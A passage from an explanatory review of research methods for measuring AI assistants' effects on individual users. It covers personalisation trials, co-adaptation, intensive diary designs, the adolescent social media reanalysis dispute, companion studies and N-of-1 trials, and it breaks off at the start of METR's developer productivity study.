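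After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less willing to act on the assistant's advice. Among those whose assistant had the questionnaire summary, the gap roughly halved by the fifth session, so a one-day trial would have exaggerated the lasting effect. The memory group's assistant had instructions on how to personalise its replies as well as memory. It had no earlier conversations to remember in the first session, so the instructions may have put people off.

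The researchers also tested judgement by asking participants to suggest unusual uses for a household item, with help from an assistant that sometimes proposed impossible ones. Participants in the personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the others did. People in the memory group accepted more of the plausible ones, but this analysis was exploratory and the result could be due to chance.

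*Tailored to you* reports mixed results from trials of persuasion. One trial found that tailoring political arguments to people's demographics or initial opinions made only a small difference, while another found that messages matched to people's psychological profiles were more persuasive than untailored ones. A small benefit from tailoring does not show that people react alike, because they may differ in ways that the model had no information about or could not use.

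### The same persona with different users

The same design can also work differently for different users. *AI Persona, Service Consumption, and User Intent Entropy* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 9,586 new users of Agnes AI, a platform that answers questions and produces images, videos, slides and reports. For 18 days, half had an assistant with a warm persona and half had a neutral one, both using the same model. The warm persona increased exchanges by 24% and files produced by 12%.

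The researchers then divided users into subgroups by their opening message. This is a valid way to form subgroups because users wrote that message before seeing the persona, so the persona could not have influenced it.

| Purpose of opening message | Exchanges in first session | Files in first session |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a task | No significant change | No significant change |
| Socialising | +16.0% | No significant change |
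| Exploring knowledge | +15.9% | +18.7% |

The overall average would mislead both a company that wanted to know whether a warm persona leads people to produce more and a user who came to complete a task. However, a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in another do not prove that the groups differ.

Li and colleagues sorted people by what they wanted on one occasion, which may not be a lasting trait. The accountant might ask for a spreadsheet in the morning and chat about her weekend in the evening. The difference between groups could therefore reflect either what people wanted at the time or lasting differences between users. To find out, researchers would have to compare the persona's effects on the same person when she has different purposes.

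These outcomes also measure use rather than benefit, since a user who produces more files may not have learned anything. Li and colleagues cite research by Bastani and colleagues in which AI help improved people's performance while they had it but lowered their performance when they later worked without it. Liu's trials on persistence found the same pattern.

### When the user shapes the treatment

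Fabes and colleagues argue that users and assistants adapt to each other. The assistant learns from a user's stated preferences and from what she accepts, rejects or avoids. She learns which requests work, and the two settle into routines. Both change between the tenth conversation and the five-hundredth. Two people in the same trial condition may therefore end up with assistants that behave quite differently.

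This breaks the requirement that everyone in a condition receive the same treatment. A trial can still estimate the average effect of giving people an adaptive assistant, but the effect on person *i* becomes

*Y<sub>i</sub>(assistant shaped by i's own use) − Y<sub>i</sub>(no assistant)*

To apply the average to a new user, one must assume that she would react like the participants and shape her assistant as they did.

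Suppose every adaptive assistant eventually becomes either agreeable or challenging, depending on how its user responds to criticism. An agreeable assistant lowers its user's reasoning score by 2 points, and a challenging one raises it by 8.

| Population | Agreeable assistants | Challenging assistants | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial participants | 70% | 30% | +1 |
| Later users | 90% | 10% | −1 |

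The average benefit measured in the trial is real, but the same product harms later users on average because more of those users discourage criticism. The effect on each user is either −2 or +8, so neither average describes any individual. To predict the effect on her, the accountant would need to know which kind of assistant hers would become.

To measure how agreeable and challenging assistants each affected their users, researchers would need to compare each group of users with similar people who had no assistant, matched on traits measured before the trial. Comparing the two groups with each other would not be enough, because participants themselves caused their assistants to become agreeable or challenging, and people who welcome criticism may reason better anyway.

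One solution is to randomise part of the adaptation. Kirk and colleagues gave a random half of their participants an assistant with memory and found that memory had little effect on attachment or well-being. Steering also kept the assistant's warmth close to its assigned level even if a user asked for a different style. This makes the comparison cleaner but removes some of the adaptation that happens with ordinary products. Researchers could also reset the assistants of randomly chosen long-term users to see what the accumulated history contributes. However, the reset itself might upset people, and Fabes and colleagues warn that even a silent model update can disrupt an established relationship.

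Fabes and colleagues present a framework but do not test it, so how much co-adaptation matters is still unknown. The small effects of memory in the two trials suggest that co-adaptation may matter little at first, but both trials were short. Kirk's participants talked to their assistant for roughly 100 to 200 minutes over the whole month, while the accountant uses hers for about 180 minutes a day. If an assistant changes substantially over hundreds of conversations, trials with new users would miss most of the effect on her.

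### What simulated users can replace

Simulated users are programs, often language models, that play the part of a person. They are a good substitute for people when studying how an assistant behaves. Kirk and colleagues used them to send requests such as "act more like a tool" mid-conversation. The steered model's style barely changed, while models given their style through written instructions changed a great deal. This let the researchers check that the treatment would last before they recruited anyone for the main trials. Simulated users could also hold hundreds of conversations with an adaptive assistant to show how far its behaviour drifts.

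Unlike a human trial, a simulation lets researchers observe both outcomes in Holland's definition, because they can run the same simulated user twice from the same starting point, once with an assistant and once without. But the difference between those outcomes is the effect on a program. It equals the effect on a real person only if the program reacts as that person would, and finding that out requires data from people.

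In a study of AI financial advice, most of the simulated users over 30 who received the advice built up meaningful savings, and many retired with more than $1 million, according to Stanford's business school. But about 40% of the real people who had written the requests for advice had less than $10,000 saved. The simulation can show what the advice recommends and where it might lead, but not whether a particular person would follow it for decades or what else would happen in her life if she did.

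## Measuring the same users many times

Intensive longitudinal designs measure the same people often enough to relate each person's outcomes to changes in that person's own AI use. A group trial doesn't show how any one participant reacts, and a four-wave panel measures each person too rarely to show this. Intensive designs come closer than surveys to showing how AI affects an individual user, but one person's measurements contain a lot of noise.

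### Prompts, diaries and logs

In experience sampling, an app prompts people several times a day, often at random moments, to report what they are doing and how they feel. In a daily diary, they answer once, usually in the evening. Device logging automatically records behaviour, such as when someone opens an AI assistant and how long they use it. Researchers can combine these methods, since a log can show that an accountant used her assistant for two hours on Tuesday but not that she was tired.

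*Bidirectional Associations of Adolescents’ Momentary Social Media Use and Negative Emotions* argues that gaps of months or years between measurements do not fit theories in which social media affects mood within moments or hours. Longer gaps also leave more time for other events to interfere.

### A slope for each person

Let *Y<sub>it</sub>* be person *i*'s outcome on occasion *t*, such as a daily reasoning score, and let *X<sub>it</sub>* be the same person's use of an assistant that day. A common model is

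*Y<sub>it</sub> = μ<sub>i</sub> + φ<sub>i</sub>(Y<sub>i,t−1</sub> − μ<sub>i</sub>) + β<sub>i</sub>(X<sub>it</sub> − X̄<sub>i</sub>) + e<sub>it</sub>*

- *μ<sub>i</sub>* is the person's usual score.
- *φ<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the last departure from that usual score that carries over to the next occasion.
- *X̄<sub>i</sub>* is the person's average use, so the second bracket measures how far today's use is above or below it.
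- *β<sub>i</sub>* is the person-specific slope, or how much the score differs for each extra hour of use.
- *e<sub>it</sub>* is everything the model leaves unexplained.

Suppose the accountant usually scores 70 and uses her assistant for three hours a day. Yesterday she scored 65. A fifth of any departure carries over, and her slope is −1 point per hour. If she uses the assistant for five hours today, the model predicts

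*70 + 0.2 × (65 − 70) − 1 × (5 − 3) = 70 − 1 − 2 = 67*

If she actually scores 72, *e<sub>it</sub>* is +5. Another user might have a slope of +1, which the usual panel model could not show.

Subtracting each person's average use, known as centring, prevents differences between heavy and light users from affecting the slope. As *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry* points out, a characteristic that never changes, such as a stable medical condition, can't distort a relation within one person. Tiredness varies from day to day, so it can still distort the relation.

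Centring also discards information. If the accountant used her assistant for exactly three hours every day, the second bracket would always be zero and her data could not be used to estimate her slope. As with random intercepts in a panel, any harm from the habit itself would be hidden in her usual score, *μ<sub>i</sub>*.

### How often to ask

The interval between measurements determines which effects a study can detect. If half of a bad mood remains after two hours, a quarter remains after four hours and less than 2% after twelve. An evening diary would miss most of the effect of an unhelpful conversation that morning. A survey every two hours would catch it, but could not detect the loss of a professional skill, because the skill would change too little between surveys.

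Random prompts also come at unequal intervals, so "the last occasion" may be an hour ago or the night before. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024) rescaled time into two-hour steps in *Changing or stable?*, a study of Dutch adolescents, so that the carry-over term always referred to the same length of time.

*From days to months* analysed 100 days of diaries from 479 adolescents at daily, weekly, fortnightly and monthly intervals. According to its full title, the effect of social media use on stress accumulated over time. However, longer intervals leave fewer data points for each person, because 100 days contain only 14 full weeks and three full months. To study slow effects in individuals, researchers therefore have to follow them for much longer.

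### How much of the variation is noise

Even if everyone reacted identically, their estimated slopes would differ by chance. To calculate how much, it helps to use standardised slopes, which show how many standard deviations the outcome differs when use is one standard deviation higher. For small slopes and roughly independent occasions, the standard error of one person's slope after *T* occasions is about 1/√*T*. If people's true slopes have a standard deviation of τ, then

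*share of observed variance that is real = τ² / (τ² + 1/T)*

The table assumes that τ is 0.20, so some people have moderately positive slopes and others moderately negative ones. Spread again means standard deviation.

| Occasions per person | Standard error of one slope | Share of variance that is real | Spread of separately estimated slopes | Spread of multilevel estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
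| 4 | 0.50 | 14% | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| 14 | 0.27 | 36% | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| 42 | 0.15 | 63% | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 126 | 0.09 | 83% | 0.22 | 0.18 |

After a two-week diary, nearly two thirds of the apparent variation between people is noise. A week with six prompts a day gives 42 measurement occasions per person and reduces that share to just over a third. Recruiting more people would not reduce it, because the precision of each person's slope depends on how often that person answers.

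Researchers who estimate each person's slope separately can therefore find differences that do not exist. With 42 occasions per person, about half of participants would have an estimated slope above 0.1 or below −0.1 even if everyone's true slope were zero.

Similar errors affect individual networks, diagrams of how one person's feelings or symptoms predict one another. Ten symptoms have 100 possible links from one occasion to the next, including each symptom's link to itself, so two people's networks can look very different by chance. Hoekstra, Epskamp and Borsboom (2023), in *Heterogeneity in Individual Network Analysis*, examined whether existing tools can separate real differences from illusory ones. They warn that researchers who treat differences between networks as evidence of deep differences between people may overlook sampling variation and low statistical power.

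Multilevel models reduce this problem by analysing everyone together. They usually assume that people's slopes follow a normal distribution, and pull each person's estimate towards the average:

*multilevel estimate = w × own slope + (1 − w) × average slope*

The weight *w* is the share of the variance in estimated slopes that reflects real differences between users. Suppose the average slope is zero and the accountant's own data give a slope of −0.40. After 14 occasions, the multilevel estimate is −0.14, with a 95% interval from about −0.46 to +0.17. If her own data gave the same slope after 42 occasions, the estimate would be −0.25 and the interval would only just exclude zero.

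The adjustment is sensible because extreme results are usually partly due to luck. But after 14 occasions, the accountant's own data have a weight of only 36% and the group average has the other 64%, so her "person-specific" estimate is mostly a population result. If she is unusual, the estimate will understate how unusual she is.

The last two columns of the table also show that slopes estimated separately for each person vary more than the true slopes, whose spread is 0.20, while multilevel estimates vary less. Counting the people whose estimates are above or below some threshold therefore gives the wrong answer with either method. A dispute over teenagers and social media was largely about this problem.

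### The social media dispute

For *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues prompted 63 people aged 14 and 15 six times a day for a week. In each answer, the adolescents rated how happy they felt on a seven-point scale and reported their social media use in the past hour. They answered 2,155 times, or about 34 times each. The researchers distinguished active use, such as sending messages, from passive use, such as looking at other people's posts.

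On average, the adolescents felt neither clearly better nor clearly worse when they had used social media. But when the researchers let the slope for passive use vary between adolescents, it ranged from −0.24 to 0.68. They treated anything between −0.1 and 0.1 as negligible and reported that 46% of the adolescents felt better after passive use, 10% felt worse and 44% felt no different.

These percentages became the study's best-known result, although they came from only one of six analyses. Beyens and colleagues ran two analyses each for social media overall, Instagram and WhatsApp, one of whether adolescents had used it and one of how long they had used it. Letting slopes differ between people significantly improved the model only in the analysis behind these percentages and in the one of time spent on Instagram. The other four results don't show that everyone reacted alike, because 34 answers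 per person are too few to detect modest differences.

Vuorre, Johannes and Przybylski (2025) reanalysed the data in *Three objections to a novel paradigm in social media effects research*. They first objected that the percentages didn't account for the uncertainty in each adolescent's slope. They treated 0.14 points on the happiness scale as the smallest difference that matters, and found one adolescent whose 95% interval lay entirely beyond it. The results for the other 62 were inconclusive, so they don't rule out an effect.

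Vuorre and colleagues also objected to using multilevel estimates to describe the population, because these estimates vary too little. The slopes for the 63 adolescents had a standard deviation of 0.27, but the model's estimate of the population standard deviation was 0.42. They recalculated the percentages from the population average (0.17) and the larger standard deviation.

| After passive use | Original percentages | Adolescents with a clear individual result | Estimate for the population (95% interval) |
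|---|---|---|---|
| Felt worse | 10% | 0% | 23% (8% to 39%) |
| No meaningful difference | 44% | 0% | 24% (17% to 37%) |
| Felt better | 46% | 2% | 53% (36% to 69%) |
| Inconclusive | | 98% | |

The correction makes the adolescents look more varied and more than doubles the estimated share who feel worse, though the comparison is rough because the original and recalculated figures use different thresholds. It also leaves almost nobody whose own reaction is known, so researchers can have reasonable evidence that some adolescents feel worse after scrolling without being able to identify one of them. A diary study of assistants could likewise leave the accountant confident that users differ but unsure which kind she is. Even the population estimates rely on the assumption that slopes follow a normal distribution, which always puts some people at both extremes.

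Vuorre and colleagues' second objection was that no existing theory claimed social media affects everyone identically, so finding variation doesn't advance any theory unless researchers can explain it. Differences in slopes may not even reflect differences in effects. If one teenager scrolls while relaxing after school and another scrolls when she can't sleep, their slopes will differ even if scrolling affects neither of them.

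Finally, they argued that by reporting percentages, the researchers were describing a population, not studying individuals as they had claimed. They also criticised the causal language in this research, because centring and time lags do not show that a correlation is causal. They recommended looking for characteristics or circumstances that explain why slopes differ.

### The reply

Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?* that describing the variation around averages was less informative than it could be. Valkenburg, Beyens and Keijsers (2024) replied in *Investigating Heterogeneity in (Social) Media Effects*. They do not address the reanalysis of the 2020 data, but they answer some of the same points with a larger study, in which 387 adolescents received 126 prompts over three weeks.

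Valkenburg and colleagues agree that averages always have noise around them, and concede that their early test for real variation was not ideal. Their newer models give an interval for each person's slope. The researchers report that when participants give fewer than 50 answers, only slopes of at least 0.20 reach statistical significance.

In the larger study, the average slope between browsing social media and well-being was zero. About 20% of the adolescents had a negative slope and 20% a positive one, not counting slopes within 0.05 of zero, which were treated as negligible. The slope was significantly negative for 5% and significantly positive for 3%. If researchers tested each adolescent separately and browsing were unrelated to anyone's well-being, chance would produce about 2.5% in each direction. Multilevel estimates should produce fewer false positives than that, so some of these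 slopes are probably real, but the evidence about any one adolescent is weak.

Valkenburg and colleagues extrapolate from the 5% to nearly four million young people in the United States. The participants came from a single Dutch school, so this figure is very uncertain even if all the negative slopes are real.

They also report that only 9% of individual slopes fell within the 95% interval around the average, and conclude that the average person is rare. That interval describes uncertainty about the average, not how much people differ, so the comparison has the same flaw as Fisher and colleagues' ratio of spreads.

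Other results support intensive measurement more strongly. The average slope between social media use and distraction was 0.18. Individual slopes were positive for 76% of adolescents and significantly positive for 38%, far more than chance would produce. Intensive measurement can therefore identify many individual reactions when effects are large enough. The same research also compared differences between adolescents with changes within them. Adolescents who used Instagram more with close friends generally felt closer to them than other adolescents did (0.17), but when adolescents used it more than usual, they felt slightly less close on average (−0.07).

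The two sides agree most on the need to explain why people differ. In one analysis, Valkenburg and colleagues found that browsing had a negative effect on 25% of adolescents who felt envy while browsing and on 13% of those who didn't. It is easier for a teenager to tell whether browsing makes her envious than to complete 126 questionnaires, but most of the envious adolescents did not show the negative effect.

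### Whether a person's slope lasts

A precise slope is useful for advice only if it is still correct when the person acts on the advice. Pouwels and colleagues followed 297 adolescents through two three-week periods about six months apart, with 126 prompts in each period.

| Outcome | Correlation between usual levels in the two periods | Correlation between slopes in the two periods |
|---|---|---|
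| Well-being | 0.73 | 0.11 |
| Self-esteem | 0.68 | 0.25 |
| Closeness to friends | 0.72 | 0.05 |

Adolescents who were happier than others in the first period were usually still happier in the second. But the adolescents with the most negative slopes for well-being in the first period were hardly more likely than others to have them in the second. Pouwels and colleagues conclude that the effects of social media on a person change substantially over time, and that three weeks of data are not enough to tailor help to an individual.

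Noise could explain part of this result. The adolescents answered about 97 prompts in the first period and 73 in the second. If their true slopes had a standard deviation of 0.1 and did not change, then by the formula above, true differences between adolescents would account for 49% of the variance in the first set of estimates and 42% in the second. The two sets would then correlate at only √(0.49 × 0.42), or about 0.45. The observed correlation for self-esteem, 0.25, is more than half of that. The correlations for well-being and friendship are much lower, which suggests that those slopes did change.

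The Netherlands also went through its first COVID-19 lockdown between the two periods, and the researchers changed how they measured social media use. Both could have made slopes look less stable than they normally would be. Pouwels and colleagues say their figures may underestimate stability.

A later diary study, *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, analysed 44,211 diaries from the same 479 adolescents as the study of stress, about 92 per person. For 60% of them, social media had negative effects across well-being, self-esteem and closeness to friends, a much larger share than in the studies that asked about the past hour. The longer interval may explain the difference, because a pleasant half-hour of scrolling could still be part of a worse day, but the samples and methods also differ.

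### From social media to assistants

*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) applies these lessons to AI. The paper argues that safety tests focus too much on single replies and identifiable incidents, and can miss harms that build up over many acceptable conversations. A user who repeatedly asks whether a disagreement proves that others can't be trusted might receive a reasonable answer each time, yet gradually find it harder to consider other explanations.

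They cite the 2020 study of adolescents as a reason to examine changes within individual users as well as averages. They suggest, as a hypothesis to test, that an assistant might help one person reflect on a worry but lead another to seek reassurance repeatedly. They do not assume that repeated use is harmful.

Li, Jiang and Liu also give reasons why assistants might influence people more than social media does. A feed mostly selects from existing posts, but an assistant can write a new answer to a user's latest objection, draw on what she has revealed about herself and remember it in later sessions. If assistants do have more influence, slopes could vary more between their users than between social media users, and could change faster. Either would make frequent measurement more valuable, although a rapidly changing slope is harder to estimate because older data soon go out of date.

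The reanalysis of the adolescents' data weakens the precedent somewhat. It supports the idea that people differ, but also shows that a week of prompts may identify almost none of the people who are worse off. A company that monitored its users this way could learn that its assistant was probably harming some of them, but not which ones.

### Intensive studies of AI companions

*Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) followed 102 people in Australia who had already used role-play companions, chatbots that act as a consistent character. For seven days, they talked to a character of their choice on a platform the researchers had built. Each day, they rated their mood with emojis when they logged in, after five minutes of conversation and after another five. They then spent a week without the platform's companions. A questionnaire measured depressive symptoms before the study, after the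 first week and after the second.

Deng and colleagues sorted participants into four groups by their initial depression, loneliness and social anxiety and analysed each group's average, but did not estimate effects for individual participants.

| Group | People | Mood during a session | Depressive symptoms in the week of use | Depressive symptoms in the week without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 57 | Rose | No clear change | No clear change |
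| Mainly anxious | 12 | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Mild distress | 10 | Rose | Fell | Reported to rise |
| High on all three problems | 23 | Rose | Fell | No significant change reported |

The study's main warning is that short-term relief can hide later deterioration, but the evidence for this is weak. Part of that evidence is a rise in symptoms among the ten people with mild distress. The paper reports a *p*-value of 0.040 for this rise, but the test statistic, *Z* = 1.05, corresponds to about 0.29, which is not significant. The mainly anxious group's average mood also fell between the first and sixth days, but the researchers tested several stretches of days, which makes chance findings more likely.

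The improvements are also hard to interpret because the study, like the one of the mental health chatbot Ash, had no comparison group. All the mood ratings came during sessions, so they can't show whether ten minutes with a companion improved someone's mood more than ten minutes of music would have.

Each person gave 21 mood ratings, which is enough to calculate their average change in mood during a session, but only over seven days. Everyone also gave the ratings at the same points in a session, so the study provides little information about how a person's mood would differ with more or less use.

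In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 110 users of Replika and Character.AI to talk to an unfamiliar, generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. After each session, participants rated the chatbot on qualities such as its apparent ability to think and act, and described their attachment to it. From the third week, their ratings became more like those they had given their own companions.

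Hwang and colleagues also estimated changes in the group rather than an effect for each user. Under the assumptions of the noise calculation, only about 14% of the variance in individual slopes measured over four occasions would reflect real differences between users. Only 84 people took part in the final week. If those who found the chatbot least like their own companion were more likely to quit, the average could have moved towards the companions' ratings without anyone changing their mind.

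Both studies therefore measured people repeatedly but reported averages. They also concerned companionship, and neither tested how well users could reason.

### Measuring reasoning again and again

People can rate their happiness in seconds, but measuring reasoning every day is harder because people improve at tests by taking them. Suppose the accountant's score rises by half a point a day through practice, or 15 points over a month. If she also uses a new assistant more each week, her slope in the model will be positive even if the assistant has no effect on her reasoning.

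Researchers can reduce practice effects by using new questions of equal difficulty and by letting people practise before the study begins. They can also account for practice by adding a steady trend to the statistical model. But that trend would also absorb any gradual decline caused by the assistant, so it could hide the harm that worries the accountant. A comparison group that takes the same tests without changing its AI use would show how much people improve through practice, but only on average. To apply that figure to the accountant, researchers would have to assume that she learns from the tests at a typical rate.

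*Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists early excitement, placebo effects and learning among the reasons why people's first weeks with an AI tool may not represent later use. Deng and colleagues recruited experienced users partly to avoid this problem. That helps for studying established habits, but it excludes the period in which habits form.

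The tests also have to separate the accountant's reasoning from the assistant's. If she answers with the assistant open, her score reflects their joint performance, which may improve while her own ability declines. A diary of assisted scores alone would not have shown the harm in Liu's trials of persistence. Researchers could include short unaided tests, or probes, at random times and use device logs to check that she didn't open the assistant, although the logs would not cover a second phone.

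A probe that people take every day has to be short, which makes each score unreliable. If half the day-to-day variation in the accountant's scores is random error, a true standardised slope of 0.20 will be estimated as 0.14 on average. Researchers would then need about twice as many days to have the same chance of detecting it.

Missed prompts can distort the results further. In Pouwels's study, adolescents completed 77% of the questionnaires in the first period and 58% in the second. If the accountant relies on her assistant most when she has a deadline but ignores prompts on those days, her slope will mainly describe her quieter days.

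Questions can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. If a user records in a diary every evening how many of the assistant's answers she checked, the question may remind her to check more of them, and she may go back to checking fewer when the study ends. Researchers could ask the question only on randomly chosen days and use logs to see whether she opens more sources after being asked. But if the effect of the reminder lasts for weeks, it will also change her behaviour on days without the question, and researchers would need to compare her with users who were never asked.

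Long and colleagues describe a trade-off among how often researchers contact participants, how much researchers learn and how much effort participants must make. For the accountant, 126 prompts would give a much more precise slope than 14. But they would interrupt her work six times a day for three weeks, so the slope might reflect her use of the assistant during a demanding study more than her use in an ordinary month.

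## Experiments on one person at a time

In a diary study, an accountant chooses when to use her AI assistant, so tiredness or a deadline may explain why she reasons worse on some days. In an N-of-1 trial, one person alternates between conditions, usually in random order. The accountant's choice of when to use the assistant then can't explain a difference between the conditions.

### From asthma drugs to a general method

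*The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) traces the testing of treatments on single patients back to 1676, when the surgeon Richard Wiseman prescribed laced stockings for a patient's swollen legs. The swelling went down, came back after someone persuaded the patient to take the stockings off, and went down again after Wiseman restored them. In 1800 John Haygarth showed how such tests can mislead by comparing a metal device for treating rheumatism with a wooden imitation. He concluded that the metal device's benefits came from the patients' imagination.

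The modern form of the design comes from McMaster University in Canada, where Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues proposed randomised trials in individual patients in *Determining Optimal Therapy* (1986). They argued that informal tests of a treatment are easily biased and that the results of large trials can be hard to apply to one person. Their interest began with a man whose asthma was poorly controlled although he took several drugs, including theophylline. He alternated between theophylline and a placebo without knowing which he was taking. After two periods on each, he ended the trial because the difference was already obvious to him. He had been much worse on theophylline. He stopped taking it, and his asthma stayed under better control on a lower dose of steroids.

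Two pairs are weak statistical evidence, because both would favour the same condition half the time even if theophylline had no effect. The result was still convincing because the difference was large, the patient did not know which drug he was taking, and the improvement lasted.

McMaster then set up a service that completed 57 such trials in two years. Mirza and colleagues report that 88% of the trials had a definite result, and that 39% of the doctors changed their treatment plans. Interest still faded. Pharmacists found matching placebos laborious to prepare, and doctors found the trials took too much time. When researchers randomly assigned patients to ordinary care or an N-of-1 trial, they generally found no dramatic benefit from the trials.

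### The procedure

*A clinician's guide for conducting randomized trials in individual patients* describes pairs of periods, with the drug in one period and a placebo in the other, in random order. The accountant could adapt this to her assistant in six steps:

1. **Question.** She chooses two conditions to compare, such as a working day with the assistant and a working day without it.
2. **Outcome.** She chooses something that matters to her and can change within a day. Here it is a short reasoning test at five o'clock, which she always takes without the assistant.
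3. **Periods.** She groups her working days into pairs and tosses a coin to decide which day of each pair includes the assistant.
4. **Washout.** If the effects of one condition might last into the next, she leaves a gap between them or ignores the first part of each period.
5. **Analysis.** Before she starts, she decides how many pairs to complete and how to compare them.
6. **Pooling.** If other people run the same trial, researchers can analyse all the results together.

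*A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs* (Daza, 2026) illustrates the fourth and fifth steps with a trial that two researchers ran on themselves to test whether a short night's sleep raises blood glucose. Each of the eight periods began with one night of either at most four hours' sleep or at least six, followed by two nights of at least six hours so that the effects could wear off. Only one of the researchers collected enough data to analyse. The original analysis found that short nights raised that person's glucose slightly (*p* = 0.023), but the researchers could no longer detect the effect after revising their statistical model (*p* = 0.66). Researchers who can choose between models after seeing the data can often determine the result by that choice.

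Researchers often pool N-of-1 trials, and about 60% of published ones belong to a series. They can adjust each person's result towards the group average, as multilevel models do with person-specific slopes. Each person in a series also goes through each condition more than once, as Senn recommends.

### Eight pairs of days

Suppose the accountant completes eight pairs of days and scores higher without the assistant in seven of them. If the assistant made no difference, each pair would be as likely to go one way as the other (ignoring ties), so the eight pairs could turn out in 2<sup>8</sup>, or 256, equally likely ways. In one of these, all eight pairs favour the day without the assistant, and in another eight, exactly seven pairs do. Just as many favour the assistant that strongly. The two-sided *p*-value is therefore

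*p = 2 × (1 + 8) / 256 = 0.07*

If all eight pairs had gone the same way, the p-value would have been 2/256, or 0.008. With five pairs, she could not get below the usual threshold of 0.05, because even five out of five gives 2/32, or 0.06.

This calculation ignores the size of the differences. Suppose that her score without the assistant minus her score with it was +2, +24, +11, +5, −19, +27, +8 and +14 points. The average is 9 points in favour of going without. She can use randomisation inference to find out how surprising that is. If the assistant had no effect on any day, she would have got the same 16 scores however the coins had landed. Only the labels "with" and "without" would have changed, which would reverse the sign of some differences. She can therefore calculate the average for all 256 combinations of signs. It is at least 9 points in either direction in 34 of them, so *p* is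 34/256, or 0.13. The evidence is weaker than it appears from the count of seven out of eight, because the one exception was large.

Randomisation inference relies on the random assignment of days, so she has to analyse the data in the way she randomised them. It doesn't require her scores to follow a normal distribution or her ability to stay constant from week to week. *Anytime-valid inference in N-of-1 trials* (Malenica, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares several schemes. Over 16 days, tossing a coin for each pair of days allows 256 schedules, choosing any eight days allows 12,870, and tossing a coin every day allows 65,536. Daily tosses could by chance give her a fortnight with the assistant and then almost no time without it, while pairing keeps the two conditions close together.

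A *p*-value doesn't tell her how large the effect might be. If her daily scores have a standard deviation of 10 points and vary independently, then after *n* pairs

*standard error of the average difference = 10 × √(2/n)*

| Pairs | Working days | Standard error | Chance of detecting a true effect of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 16 | 5.0 | 17% |
| 20 | 40 | 3.2 | 35% |
| 50 | 100 | 2.0 | 71% |
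| 100 | 200 | 1.4 | 94% |

With eight pairs, she would usually miss a true loss of 5 points. She would need 63 pairs, or about six months of working days, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

### What the trial estimates

The result is an average over the accountant's days, in the same way that a group trial's result is an average over people. It doesn't show what the assistant did to her on any particular Tuesday. Piccininni, Stensrud and colleagues (2024), in *Causal inference for N-of-1 trials*, define this average with a simple model of her score on day *k*:

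*Y<sub>k</sub> = f(A<sub>k</sub>, U, ε<sub>k</sub>)*

*A<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if she has the assistant that day and 0 if she doesn't. *U* stands for everything about her that stays the same during the trial, and *ε<sub>k</sub>* for the chance influences of that day. The target is the average difference between having and not having the assistant for someone with her value of *U*:

*E[Y<sub>k</sub>(1) − Y<sub>k</sub>(0) | U = u]*

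Under this model, her average score with the assistant minus her average score without it is an unbiased estimate of the target. The model assumes that she follows the schedule. It also assumes that the function *f* never changes, which rules out practice effects and a slow decline, and that yesterday's condition and score don't affect today's score. These last two assumptions are close to the ones that make a light switch easy to test in Holland's account. Piccininni and colleagues show how to relax them, but researchers then have to specify how the past affects the present.

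Carryover is the hardest of these problems. In an example from *Person as Population* (Daza, 2019), someone always scores 1 without a treatment. With it, the person scores 6 if the previous period was untreated but only 2 if it was treated, so the effect is 5 after a break and 1 otherwise. A long trial with a coin toss for every period would give an average difference of 3. If the toss instead set the order within each pair of periods, the average would be 4, because three quarters of the treated periods would follow an untreated one. With a long enough washout, it would be 5. Someone who used the treatment all the time would gain only 1, so if the accountant wants to know about daily use, a trial with washouts could measure the wrong effect.

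Liang and Recht (2023), in *Randomization Inference When N Equals One*, estimate the carryover instead of waiting for it to fade. In their model, each day of use adds something to the score on that day and on later days:

*Y<sub>t</sub> = g<sub>0</sub>A<sub>t</sub> + g<sub>1</sub>A<sub>t−1</sub> + g<sub>2</sub>A<sub>t−2</sub> + … + e<sub>t</sub>*

Suppose a day with the assistant lowers the accountant's score by 2 points that day, 1 point the next day, half a point the day after, and so on. The immediate effect is −2, but using it every day would eventually lower her score by 4 points. The model can recover both numbers if the effects of different days add up and a day of use has the same effect in March as in June. The second condition would fail for a user who is still learning how to work with an assistant.

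### Looking at the results early

The accountant will want to check her results before six months are up. If she tests after every ten pairs of a 50-pair trial and stops as soon as *p* falls below 0.05, her chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 14%, because random variation could produce a significant result at any of the five tests.

A bet with play money shows how a method can allow for this. She starts with £1 and, before each pair, bets half her money that she will score higher without the assistant. A win multiplies her money by 1.5 and a loss halves it. If the assistant has no effect, the bets are fair, and her chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 1 in 20, however long she plays. She can therefore check her results after every pair and stop when she has £20. Eight wins in a row would give her £25.63, but seven wins and one loss would leave her with £8.54, so she would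 have to continue.

Malenica and colleagues use a more informative version of this idea, called a confidence sequence, which gives a range for the effect so far. The participant can recalculate the range at any time without raising the overall risk of error above the chosen level, but it is wider than the range an ordinary analysis would give at a single planned date. They developed it for trials run through apps, where people may lose interest if they have to answer questions for months without feedback. In a trial of reasoning, however, feedback may distort the results, because someone who sees that she is doing worse with the assistant may try less hard on the days she uses it.

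### METR's developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment in which the same people worked both with and without AI. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with models from Anthropic.

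| Who estimated the effect | Change in time per task when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Developers, before the tasks | −24% |
| Developers, after the study | −20% |
| Economists, predicting the result | −39% |
| Machine learning experts, predicting the result | −38% |
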